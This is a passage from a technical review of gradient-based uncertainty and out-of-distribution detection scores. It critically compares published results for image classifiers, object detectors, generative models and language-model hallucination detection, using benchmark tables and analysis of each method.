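This result is weakened by the fact that the entire gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version had AUROCs of 50.5% and 50.2%. On the other four pairings, both versions average about 93%. AUROCs so close to chance suggest that the score hardly varied between images. That would happen if b were larger in magnitude than the new image's gradient for almost every weight. Adding the new gradient would not flip the signs of those entries, so their contribution to the change in the L1 norm would average to zero over the labels, by the same identity that makes NEGrad zero. Igoe and colleagues do not report the size of b, so this is only a possible explanation.

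A more basic limitation of the design is also that the vector b is the same for every new image, so it cannot measure how hard it would be to learn the new image and the old ones together. If the network already fits its training images, b is close to zero and BatchGrad is nearly the same as ExGrad. The last-layer results support this, since the two scores differ by at most 1.1 percentage points in any pairing. The comparison between layers is therefore better evidence against the hypothesis than the BatchGrad results are.

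### Wang and Ji's reply

Wang and Ji accepted in 2024 that earlier gradient scores often do no better than simple functions of the output, and tried to design one that does. The result was REGrad, which weights each class's squared gradient norm by the square root of its probability. If they had used only the last layer, the objection of Igoe and colleagues would still apply, because the score would again be a product of feature size and a function of the output:

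S_RE = ‖h‖₂² · Σₖ √pₖ ‖eₖ − p‖₂²

Here eₖ is the list with a 1 for class k and zeros elsewhere. The full method uses every layer, with weights that grow exponentially towards the output. In the CIFAR-100 network, each layer counts about 1.5 times as much as the one before it, so the layer ten steps before the last counts less than 2% as much as the last. The method also averages the gradients over the image and 100 slightly noisy copies, because Wang and Ji consider the gradient of a single image too noisy.

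They compared it with entropy on eight pairings and averaged the AUROC with the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of how well a score separates two groups. With networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average was 94.56% for their method and 92.70% for entropy. With networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-100, the gap was much wider, with 85.91% for their method and 68.83% for entropy. The next table gives only the AUROCs and shows how they change as the parts of the method are added one at a time.

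| Trained on → unfamiliar data | Entropy | ExGrad | REGrad alone | With layer weights | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → Omniglot | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| MNIST → clothing | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 89.8 | 88.2 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
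| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 53.4 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100 → LSUN | 42.3 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.1 |

The full method beats entropy by about 35 percentage points in the two CIFAR-100 tests, which account for nearly nine tenths of its total gain. In the other six tests, it leads by 1.5 points on average. Each added part usually helps a little, but layer weighting makes a large difference only for CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

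The method has two settings, the strength of the layer weighting and the amount of noise in the copies, whereas entropy has none. Wang and Ji used three layer weightings for their four networks and say they chose settings by overall performance across their experiments. They do not describe using a separate set of unfamiliar images for this choice, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. But tuning cannot explain the CIFAR-100 results, because REGrad alone, which has no settings, leads entropy there by 28 and 37 points. In the other six tests, REGrad alone leads by only half a point on average.

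The better scores also take longer to compute. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, computing entropy took 3 seconds, ExGrad 35 and the full method 76. Wang and Ji processed images one at a time for the gradient scores and in batches of 32 for the others, so part of the difference comes from their implementation.

### What the CIFAR-100 results establish

In the CIFAR-100 network, gradients clearly contain information that the predicted probabilities lack. Entropy did about as well as guessing on house numbers and worse than guessing on LSUN's scenes, so the network tended to be more confident about those scenes than about its own test images. GradNorm's output factor, which Wang and Ji list under ExGrad's name, did no better, with AUROCs of 50.4% and 41.7%, but ExGrad reached 80.0% and 76.9%. In the previous section's terms, the logits must have been so much more sensitive to the weights on unfamiliar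 images that this outweighed the effect of confidence.

How often the output fails like this is less clear. For a much smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues found that the highest probability separated house numbers from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 72.6%, and energy with 76.4%. The output's failure therefore seems specific to the 152-layer network that Wang and Ji trained, not to CIFAR-100 in general. One network trained in one way is not enough to show that large networks usually fail like this, though they may.

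The main claim of Igoe and colleagues concerned features and output together, so these results do not refute it. The same CIFAR-100 table includes a last-layer Laplace approximation, which combines the features with the output and a covariance estimated from the training data. Its AUROCs were 80.1% and 76.5%, almost the same as ExGrad's. So at least part of the information missing from the output was in the features, and ExGrad's advantage is that it needs no training data.

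Another result from the same network also suggests that feature size, or something closely related to it in the last few layers, separated the images. UNGrad, which gives every label equal weight, had an AUROC of only 44.3% against SVHN, but this rose to 82.4% with a strong weighting towards the last layers. In the last layer itself, the L1 form of UNGrad measures only feature size. Wang and Ji did not test feature size on its own or multiplied by energy, so it is unknown whether the full method beats the best score from a forward pass.

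Such a comparison is needed because the factorisation into feature size and output is exact only for the last layer. In an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient is the product of two lists, the layer's input and the error backpropagated to its output, but that error depends on all the later weights and on which units are active, as well as on the predicted probabilities. In a convolutional layer, the gradient is a sum over positions in the image and generally does not split into two factors. Two images with identical final features and predictions must have the same last-layer score, but their gradients in earlier layers can differ.

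Earlier layers seem to contribute in some of Wang and Ji's tests. For the SVHN network with CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar data, REGrad had an AUROC of 88.2% with the last layer alone, 90.2% with equal weights for all layers and 90.7% with the chosen weighting. For the CIFAR-100 network with SVHN as unfamiliar data, the corresponding figures were 86.7%, 81.4% and 87.3%, so the last layer alone performed nearly as well as the chosen weighting. The feature-extraction hypothesis suggests that earlier layers should contribute more than this.

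### Ranking errors and choosing training examples

The advantage over entropy almost disappears when the task is to predict which answers are wrong. Wang and Ji sorted each network's predictions from certain to uncertain and measured how much more accurate the network was on the more certain ones. On their scale, a random order scores 0 and higher is better. The full method averaged 0.904 over the four datasets, entropy 0.902 and ExGrad 0.897.

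On CIFAR-100, entropy predicted the network's errors slightly better than the full method, scoring 0.863 against 0.858. Wang and Ji's explanation is that entropy mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, which also predicts errors well. The network's probabilities were a good guide to its errors on familiar photographs but useless for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar. A gradient score that helps with unfamiliar images may therefore not help someone whose inputs all resemble the training data.

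Active learning is a closer test of epistemic uncertainty. It uses a score to select which unlabelled examples people should label next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so labelling the examples where it is highest should improve the network quickly. Wang and Ji began with between 20 and 1,000 labelled images, depending on the dataset. In each of ten rounds, they added the highest-scoring images and retrained a small network. Averaged over the rounds and the four datasets, accuracy was 48.8% with their method, 47.1% with ExGrad and 46.0% with entropy.

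The comparison lacks a baseline that selects images at random, but NEGrad may serve as a rough substitute. It is zero for every input in exact arithmetic, so rounding error should mostly determine which images it selects. Average accuracy with NEGrad was 46.9%, higher than with entropy and 0.2 percentage points below ExGrad. The full method beat NEGrad by 1.9 points on average, but most of that lead came from MNIST, where results also varied by several points between runs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the lead was about 0.2 points. These results are weak evidence that gradient size can be used to identify the examples from which a network would learn most.

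### Other architectures and current benchmarks

GradNorm's results vary widely even between convolutional networks trained on the same data. Huang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 93.1% for a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, textures and two collections of scenes. OpenOOD v1.5 reports an average of 57.6% for a wider 18-layer network on images very different from the training data. The two sets of unfamiliar images largely overlap, so most of the gap probably comes from the networks and their training. Seleznova and colleagues note that OOD detection results can also change substantially with the random seed used in training. Wang and Ji averaged over three runs, but Huang and colleagues used a single ImageNet network for their main result.

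Vision transformers usually change the feature factor by applying layer normalisation just before the classifier. This step subtracts the mean from the features and divides them by their standard deviation, so all inputs have features of nearly the same length. *GEODE* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to its training method, which relies on differences in feature size. Taking the features from before normalisation during training did not solve the problem in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, but that transformer also classified familiar images poorly, with an accuracy of 74.4%.

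If the feature size were constant, last-layer GradNorm would depend only on the output factor. In practice the feature size still varies somewhat, because normalisation fixes the features' L2 norm (apart from a learned rescaling) while GradNorm uses their L1 norm. This variation can affect the ranking, because with 1,000 classes the output factor is nearly the same for a certain prediction and for one spread evenly over 20 classes. A 3% difference in the features' L1 norm would outweigh this gap, whether or not it is related to familiarity. This may partly explain why GradNorm did worse than guessing on ViT-B/16 in the 2026 paper on bounding-box scoring, although it did well on ResNet50.

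GradNorm's output factor may also be a weakness. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) finds that on vision transformers, plain GradNorm does worse than versions that first filter the features by projection. The paper attributes this to features from pretraining, which can make a transformer unjustifiably confident about unfamiliar images. The projection removes some of this confidence, so the predictions for those images move closer to uniform and GradNorm's output factor shrinks, as it should. Because the projection changes the forward pass, the improvement again suggests that GradNorm's weakness lies in the features and the output.

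Changing the architecture affects other detectors besides GradNorm. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet, and on four vision transformers. Methods based on distances or higher-order statistics of the features held up comparatively well on the transformers, while those that reshape particular activations became much worse. The paper takes this as evidence that researchers have unintentionally tuned many detectors to convolutional networks. Newer gradient-based methods have moved away from the plain norm. *GROOD* (2023) reports higher AUROCs than baselines under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, but it uses synthetic OOD data.

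Wang and Ji's method uses all layers, so it does not depend on the length of the final features alone. In four tests on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its AUROCs were between 88.4% and 96.6%, compared with 85.5% to 92.4% for ExGrad and 53.0% to 72.8% for GradNorm. In all four tests, the method did better than it had on convolutional networks, by 2 to 9 percentage points. But the comparison on transformers did not include entropy or any other score computed from the output alone, so it does not show whether the gradients added anything there.

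## Results for object detectors, generative models and language models

An image classifier gives one label per image, so it is easy to decide what to differentiate. An object detector returns a list of boxes, an image generator assigns a probability density to a whole picture, and a language model writes an answer token by token. Each needs its own gradient score, and it is again uncertain whether the gradient adds anything to what a forward pass provides.

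### Errors of object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image. It gives each box a class and a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that an object is there. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021), Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues adapted the predicted-label score of Oberdiek and colleagues to these networks. The version they published in 2023 has more extensive tests and a more modest conclusion. In the 2021 abstract they reported an improvement over Monte Carlo dropout, while in the later one they described gradients as on par with the best existing methods.

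The main difficulty is that the training loss compares all of the detector's boxes with all the labelled objects at once. If a researcher treats one predicted box as the only correct label, the loss penalises every other box, including the correct ones. The gradient then mostly measures how much the network would have to change to stop predicting those boxes. Comparing the box only with itself also fails, because the loss for its position is a distance, which would be zero. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore compare the box with its "candidates", the boxes of the same class that overlap it enough and have a high enough score. A detector normally produces many such near-duplicates for each object and discards all but the best.

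Since the chosen box matches itself perfectly, the position part of this gradient must come from the other candidates. This part is large when the candidates give different positions for the object. Part of the signal is therefore the spread of the detector's own outputs, which one can also measure without gradients.

The detection loss is a sum of separate terms for the class, the position and, in some detectors, the score. Riedlinger and colleagues compute the gradient of each term with respect to each of the last two layers. For YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, this gives six gradients per box. They reduce each gradient to six numbers: its L1 and L2 norms and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its entries. A second model, built from many small decision trees, uses the resulting 36 numbers to predict whether the box is correct. Another model of the same kind predicts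 how well the box overlaps the true one.

They justify the method with a result about the gradient norm ‖g‖ and the probability ε that the prediction at a given input is wrong. The norm is larger on average for wrong predictions than for correct ones if and only if ‖g‖ and ε have a positive covariance. This follows almost directly from the definition of a conditional average:

E[‖g‖ | wrong] = E[‖g‖ε] / E[ε]

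The right-hand side exceeds E[‖g‖] exactly when the covariance is positive. The result therefore restates the condition for a useful score without giving any reason to expect that the condition holds. It also covers errors of every kind, including those caused by randomness in the labels. If an input's label is random and differs from the best prediction 30% of the time, ε is 0.3 even with unlimited training data.

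The table shows how well the second model separated correct from incorrect YOLOv3 boxes with different sets of features. The figures are AUROCs in percent on Pascal VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, and on KITTI, a collection of street scenes. MetaDetect is a set of statistics about the near-duplicate boxes.

| Features | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 90.7 | 83.0 | 96.5 |
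| All class probabilities | 93.8 | 82.9 | 97.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (30 passes) | 96.7 | 89.0 | 97.6 |
| Ensemble of five detectors | 96.9 | 89.0 | 98.0 |
| MetaDetect | 95.8 | 87.2 | 98.2 |
| Gradients | 95.8 | 88.1 | 98.0 |
| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 97.7 | 91.1 | 98.6 |
| The same three plus gradients | 98.0 | 91.7 | 98.7 |

Gradients alone did about as well as methods that run the network many times. Adding them to the other three methods raised the AUROC by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but this gain was several times the variation between cross-validation runs. Gradients helped more in estimating a predicted box's overlap with the true box, raising the share of variance explained from 69.4% to 72.3% on Pascal VOC and from 54.1% to 56.1% on COCO.

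The improvement could matter in practice. With the threshold set so that the detector missed about 100 of the 1,152 pedestrians in the KITTI evaluation images, adding gradients to the three other methods removed roughly 100 false alarms. The full combination produced about 250 fewer false alarms than the detector's own score. With gradients from the last layer only, the system processed 34.8 images per second, compared with 31.5 for dropout, 9.2 for the ensemble and 43.5 for the detector alone.

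These results show that gradients contain information missing from the outputs they were compared with, but not that the backward pass is needed to obtain it. In the last layers, the gradient combines the network's internal features with the prediction error, and none of the other methods gave those features to the second model. A second model that received the features directly might do as well as one that received gradients. Igoe and colleagues found a similar result in image classifiers when they multiplied feature size by output scores. The second model also learned from labelled boxes whether large or small gradients indicate errors, so its success does not show which of the two does. Riedlinger and colleagues did not test unfamiliar objects, because the field has no established definition of OOD for individual boxes.

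### Why likelihood fails in generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images and can produce new ones. Many such models also assign a probability density p(x) to any image x. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that flagging images with a low density often fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Dauncey and colleagues reproduced the effect with Glow, which turns noise into images through invertible steps, and also found it in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

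The failure is less strange given that density is probability divided by volume, so a model can assign a high density to a kind of image it would almost never generate. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that, if the space of all possible images has volume 1, all the handwritten digits of MNIST lie in a region of smooth, simple images with a volume below 10⁻¹¹⁶. If a model gives this region a total probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰, the average density there is still above 10⁶⁶.

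Volume also depends on how a computer stores the image. When Dauncey and colleagues converted twenty CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the negative log-density changed by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per stored number. In Nalisnick and colleagues' original experiment, the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 1.07 bits. Changing the colour format could therefore reverse a detector's decision for some images without changing the picture.

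The parameter gradient does not have this problem. If t is the converted version of image x, its log-density is

log p(t) = log p(x) − log V(x)

where V(x) is the factor by which the conversion stretches volumes around x. This factor does not depend on the weights, so it disappears when one differentiates with respect to them, and both versions of the image have the same gradient. This removes one cause of the likelihood's failure, but it does not guarantee that unfamiliar images have unusual gradients.

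### A score for each layer

Dauncey and colleagues measure the gradient of l(x) = log p(x) with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how large and how correlated the gradient's entries usually are on images from the model itself:

R(x) = ∇l(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇l(x)

Like the parameter covariance Σ in gᵀΣg, the inverse matrix reduces the influence of directions in which the gradient is usually large. For images drawn from the model, the average of R is the trace of F⁻¹F, which equals the number of weights. In theory, a familiar image should therefore have a typical gradient size rather than one near zero, and a much smaller gradient would be as unusual as a much larger one. This differs from the common intuition used to motivate the method, that a trained model has small gradients on its training data and large ones elsewhere.

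Their Glow model has about 44 million weights, so F would take up about 7,700 terabytes. Within each layer, they replace it with a single number times the identity matrix. This is a weaker form of the isotropy assumption, since every layer keeps its own scale. In samples of weights from individual layers, they found that the diagonal entries of F were on average about five times as large as the others. But the off-diagonal entries could still matter together. In a sample of 50 weights, each row has 49 of them, and their sum would be almost ten times as large as the diagonal entry if none of them cancelled. A strong diagonal also does not mean that its entries are equal, which the approximation assumes.

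The method has three steps:

1. Compute the squared L2 norm of the gradient in each layer j, and take its logarithm, aⱼ.
2. On familiar images held back from training, find the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of aⱼ for each layer.
3. For a new image, add up how far each layer deviates from its usual value:

S(x) = Σⱼ (aⱼ − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²)

Gradient sizes differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a few layers would dominate the norm of the whole gradient without the standardisation in step 3. The standardisation also makes the score invariant to rescaling a whole layer, though not to rescaling single units within it.

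Unusually small gradients also count as signs of unfamiliarity in S, because the deviation is squared. In a layer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, values of 3.5 and 0.5 would each add 4.5 to the score. Good results for S are therefore evidence that unfamiliar images have unusual gradients, but not necessarily large ones. Dauncey and colleagues' plots of individual layers do mostly show larger gradients on unfamiliar images.

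They trained models on five image collections and tested each with the other four, which gives twenty pairings. They compared their method with the typicality test, which flags an image when its log-density is far from the training average in either direction. For diffusion models, a full estimate of the log-density took about a minute per image, so they used only the model's last denoising step. The table gives mean AUROCs in percent over the twenty pairings, for single images and for batches of five images from the same source.

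| Model | Typicality, one image | Gradients, one image | Typicality, five images | Gradients, five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 72.6 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 96.9 |
| Diffusion | 70.4 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 87.9 |

With single images, the gradient method beat typicality in 17 of the 20 pairings for Glow, but in only 10 for the diffusion models. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that the method does better with Glow because Glow has 1,353 layers to measure, compared with 276 in the diffusion model. With a variational autoencoder that generated poor images, typicality averaged 50.0% and the gradient method 54.2%, so neither method worked well on a model that had learned its training data badly.

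Some serious failures are not visible in the averages. With the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient method had an AUROC of only 55.7% against house numbers, compared with 90.1% for typicality. Dauncey and colleagues argue that there is no clear reason for a model trained on varied photographs to reject other natural images, citing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as an example. This is reasonable for those two collections but hardly explains house numbers. With the Glow model trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the AUROC for celebrity faces was 30.0%, so the gradients of the faces must have been closer to the ImageNet average than those of most ImageNet images. A varied training set has a wide range of normal gradients, and a narrow but unfamiliar collection can fall in the middle of that range.

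The benchmark does not include the plain norm of the whole gradient, so it does not measure how much dividing the gradient into layers helps. Dauncey and colleagues do not claim that their method outperforms two similar gradient methods that other groups developed at about the same time. They name large language models as an important case still to test.

### A gradient score for whole answers

The sequence score of Grünefeld and colleagues, ‖ḡ‖², estimates the posterior variance of an answer's mean token probability. It includes cross-terms g_tᵀg_s between the gradients of different tokens. If the posterior has variance σ² in every direction, σ²g_tᵀg_s is approximately the covariance between the probabilities of tokens t and s. Suppose the answer is "Marie Curie" and both names depend on the same uncertain association in the model. Their probabilities then rise and fall together as the weights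 vary, so averaging over the tokens does not cancel the variation, whereas it would partly cancel if the names depended on unrelated weights.

One backward pass gives the gradient of the mean, including all the cross-terms, whereas measuring each of the T tokens separately would take T passes. When the cross-terms are negligible, the sequence score is (1/T²)Σ‖g_t‖², while the average of the separate squared norms is (1/T)Σ‖g_t‖². These differ by a factor of T, which varies from answer to answer, so Grünefeld and colleagues are not quite right to state that the two approaches coincide in this case.

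Predictable words make the effect of length stronger. A token with a probability near 1 has a gradient close to zero but still counts towards T. If a model writes a ten-token sentence instead of only the two-token name, and the eight extra tokens are predictable, the summed gradient hardly changes but the score falls by a factor of 25. The uncertainty about the name is the same in both answers. Grünefeld and colleagues do not report a test that controls for answer length.

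The companion aleatoric score needs only the forward pass. They define it as the average of p_t(1 − p_t) over the tokens, but when discussing the computation required, they give p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean token probability. The results can differ greatly; for two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the first formula gives 0.01 and the second 0.25.

### Predicting correct answers

Grünefeld and colleagues tested whether these scores predict when a language model answers correctly. They used four models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, OLMo with 1 billion and Phi-4 with 14 billion. They tested the models on TriviaQA, which contains factual questions with unambiguous answers, such as the title of Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography, and on TruthfulQA, which contains questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens to people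 who swallow watermelon seeds. They used another language model to check whether each answer had the same meaning as an accepted one.

They compared the scores with three methods that generate additional answers. P(True) samples five alternatives and includes them in a prompt for the model to judge whether its original answer is true. The confidence score is the probability of the reply "True". Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. For example, if five answers are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and two are "Lyon", the groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. Naive entropy ignores meaning, so it treats these as three different answers and gives 1.03.

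For each method, Grünefeld and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict correctness from the method's score. The combined method uses both the epistemic and aleatoric scores, and the others use one score each. The table gives each method's mean AUROC over the four models.

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Naive entropy | 0.52 | 0.51 |
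| Aleatoric score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic score | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On TruthfulQA, the combined gradient and aleatoric score beat all three comparison methods by a statistically significant margin, but most of its success came from the aleatoric score, which uses no gradient. Adding the gradient score raised the AUROC by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054). On TriviaQA, the gradient score alone did little better than guessing, and adding it to the aleatoric score raised the AUROC by 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

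Even on TruthfulQA, adding the gradient improved results for only two of the four models. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for Phi-4 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for OLMo, but fell from 0.61 to 0.58 for Llama 2 and from 0.69 to 0.68 for Llama 3.2. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may have seen more of the relevant training data and so have fewer gaps in their knowledge. With only four models, which also differ in size and design, other explanations are possible. The gradient score also depends on length, so part of the gain could come from a link between an answer's length and its correctness. Adding the number of tokens, instead of the gradient, to the aleatoric score would test this.

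### Whether models are stably wrong

Grünefeld and colleagues explain the TriviaQA result by arguing that a model can memorise a false fact as firmly as a true one. If the training text repeats a wrong date often enough, every plausible setting of the weights will reproduce it. The answer is then wrong but the posterior variance is small, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would miss the error. This is possible in principle, because posterior variance measures only how much the plausible weights disagree.

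Their results support only part of this explanation. The aleatoric score has an AUROC of 0.60 on both benchmarks, so the models' token probabilities were as informative about factual errors as about misconceptions. P(True) reached 0.69 on TriviaQA, so the models often had some information that their answers were wrong, although the paper describes uncertainty and correctness as largely independent on that benchmark. The gradient score differed by only 0.03 between the benchmarks, less than its standard deviation of 0.07 on each. The benchmarks therefore differ mainly in P(True), which is understandably lower on TruthfulQA because that benchmark selects for beliefs that a model is likely to share.

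Grünefeld and colleagues interpret the competition between a popular false answer and a true one in TruthfulQA as epistemic conflict. But if the training text contains both answers, part of the uncertainty is aleatoric by the usual definition, because the next word is partly random given the preceding text, and more text of the same kind would not remove that randomness.

Two other explanations fit the TriviaQA result equally well. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability near 1, saturation makes the gradient small even when plausible weight settings disagree. The plain norm may also be a poor estimate of the posterior variance in models of this size, but nobody in this study measured how accurate it is. One could decide between the explanations by sampling several plausible weight settings, at least for a small part of the model, and asking the same questions again. If the wrong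 answers change between settings, the gradient score has missed the disagreement; otherwise, the models are stably wrong.

Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements) than other researchers have assumed. They cite, among others, Liu and colleagues (2026) on noise injection and Park and colleagues (2026) on knowledge distillation. Without the test above, the near-chance result is evidence against the gradient score but not against other measures of epistemic uncertainty.

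They also report only weak rank correlations between the gradient score and P(True), from −0.10 to −0.27, and take this as evidence that the two capture different information. A random number would be nearly uncorrelated with P(True) too, so the low correlation is useful only where the gradient score also predicts correctness.

### Why the score does not transfer between models

Grünefeld and colleagues found that classifiers fitted on other models did no better than chance on a new model, which matters to users who have no labelled answers for that model. The table gives the AUROCs of a logistic regression on the gradient score, fitted either on the tested model itself or on the other three. The last column uses scores divided by the squared length of each model's weight vector.

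| Tested model | Fitted on itself | Fitted on the other three | Same, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthfulQA* | | | |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| OLMo | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| *TriviaQA* | | | |
| Llama 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| OLMo | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

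The transferred regression averaged 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. Adding the aleatoric score did not help on average, and individual models scored between 0.33 and 0.61 with it.

With a single input, a logistic regression can only rank answers by gradient size in ascending or descending order, so its AUROC on a new model depends only on which order it learned. In five of the table's eight rows, the transferred regression's AUROC is exactly 1 minus that of the model's own regression, because the two learned opposite orders. For Phi-4 on TruthfulQA, gradient size was as informative as before, but the transferred regression ranked the answers in the wrong order.

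Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the relation between gradient size and correctness has no consistent direction across models. However, the direction may be consistent within each model and hidden by pooling the models. Suppose one model has gradient scores between 1 and 2 and is right 30% of the time, while another has scores between 10 and 20 and is right 80% of the time. Even if wrong answers have the larger gradients in both models, a regression on the pooled data will associate large gradients with correct answers.

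The normalised results show that pooling scores across models affects the learned direction. Dividing by the squared weight length multiplies all of a model's scores by the same constant, so it cannot change the order of answers within any model, yet it reversed the learned direction in two of the eight cases. Replacing each score with its rank among the same model's answers would remove the differences in scale without requiring labels. If transfer still failed, the direction would really vary between models. Until someone tests this, a user needs labelled answers from the model in question to know how to interpret the score.

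### Speed, memory and access to the weights

The gradient score's clearest advantage is speed. After the model had generated its answer, the score took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per question on one high-end processor, while P(True) took 3 to 7 seconds and semantic entropy took 5 to 11. Nearly all of this 46- to 107-fold difference comes from generating the additional answers that P(True) and semantic entropy require. The aleatoric score needs neither additional answers nor a backward pass, and it predicted correctness better than the gradient score on both benchmarks, so it is the more relevant comparison for computing time.

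The backward pass also needs more memory than ordinary use of the model, although Grünefeld and colleagues give no measurements. Phi-4's 14 billion weights take up about 7 gigabytes at 4 bits each, while a full gradient at 16 bits per entry takes up 28 gigabytes. The squared norm is a sum over layers, so a program can avoid storing the full gradient by computing one layer's gradient at a time, adding its squared length to the total and discarding it. The program must still keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

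All four tested models had weights compressed to about 4 bits. Common software for such models keeps the compressed weights fixed and computes gradients only for the parts stored at higher precision, such as the normalisation layers. Grünefeld and colleagues do not state whether their norms include the compressed weights. If the norms exclude these weights, the reported scores measure sensitivity to only a small part of each network, which would affect both how accurate the scores are and how quickly they can be computed.

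Finally, a backward pass requires access to the model's weights. Someone who uses a language model through a company's online service receives only text and sometimes token probabilities, so they cannot compute a parameter gradient. Semantic entropy requires little more than repeated answers, and the aleatoric score requires only the token probabilities.
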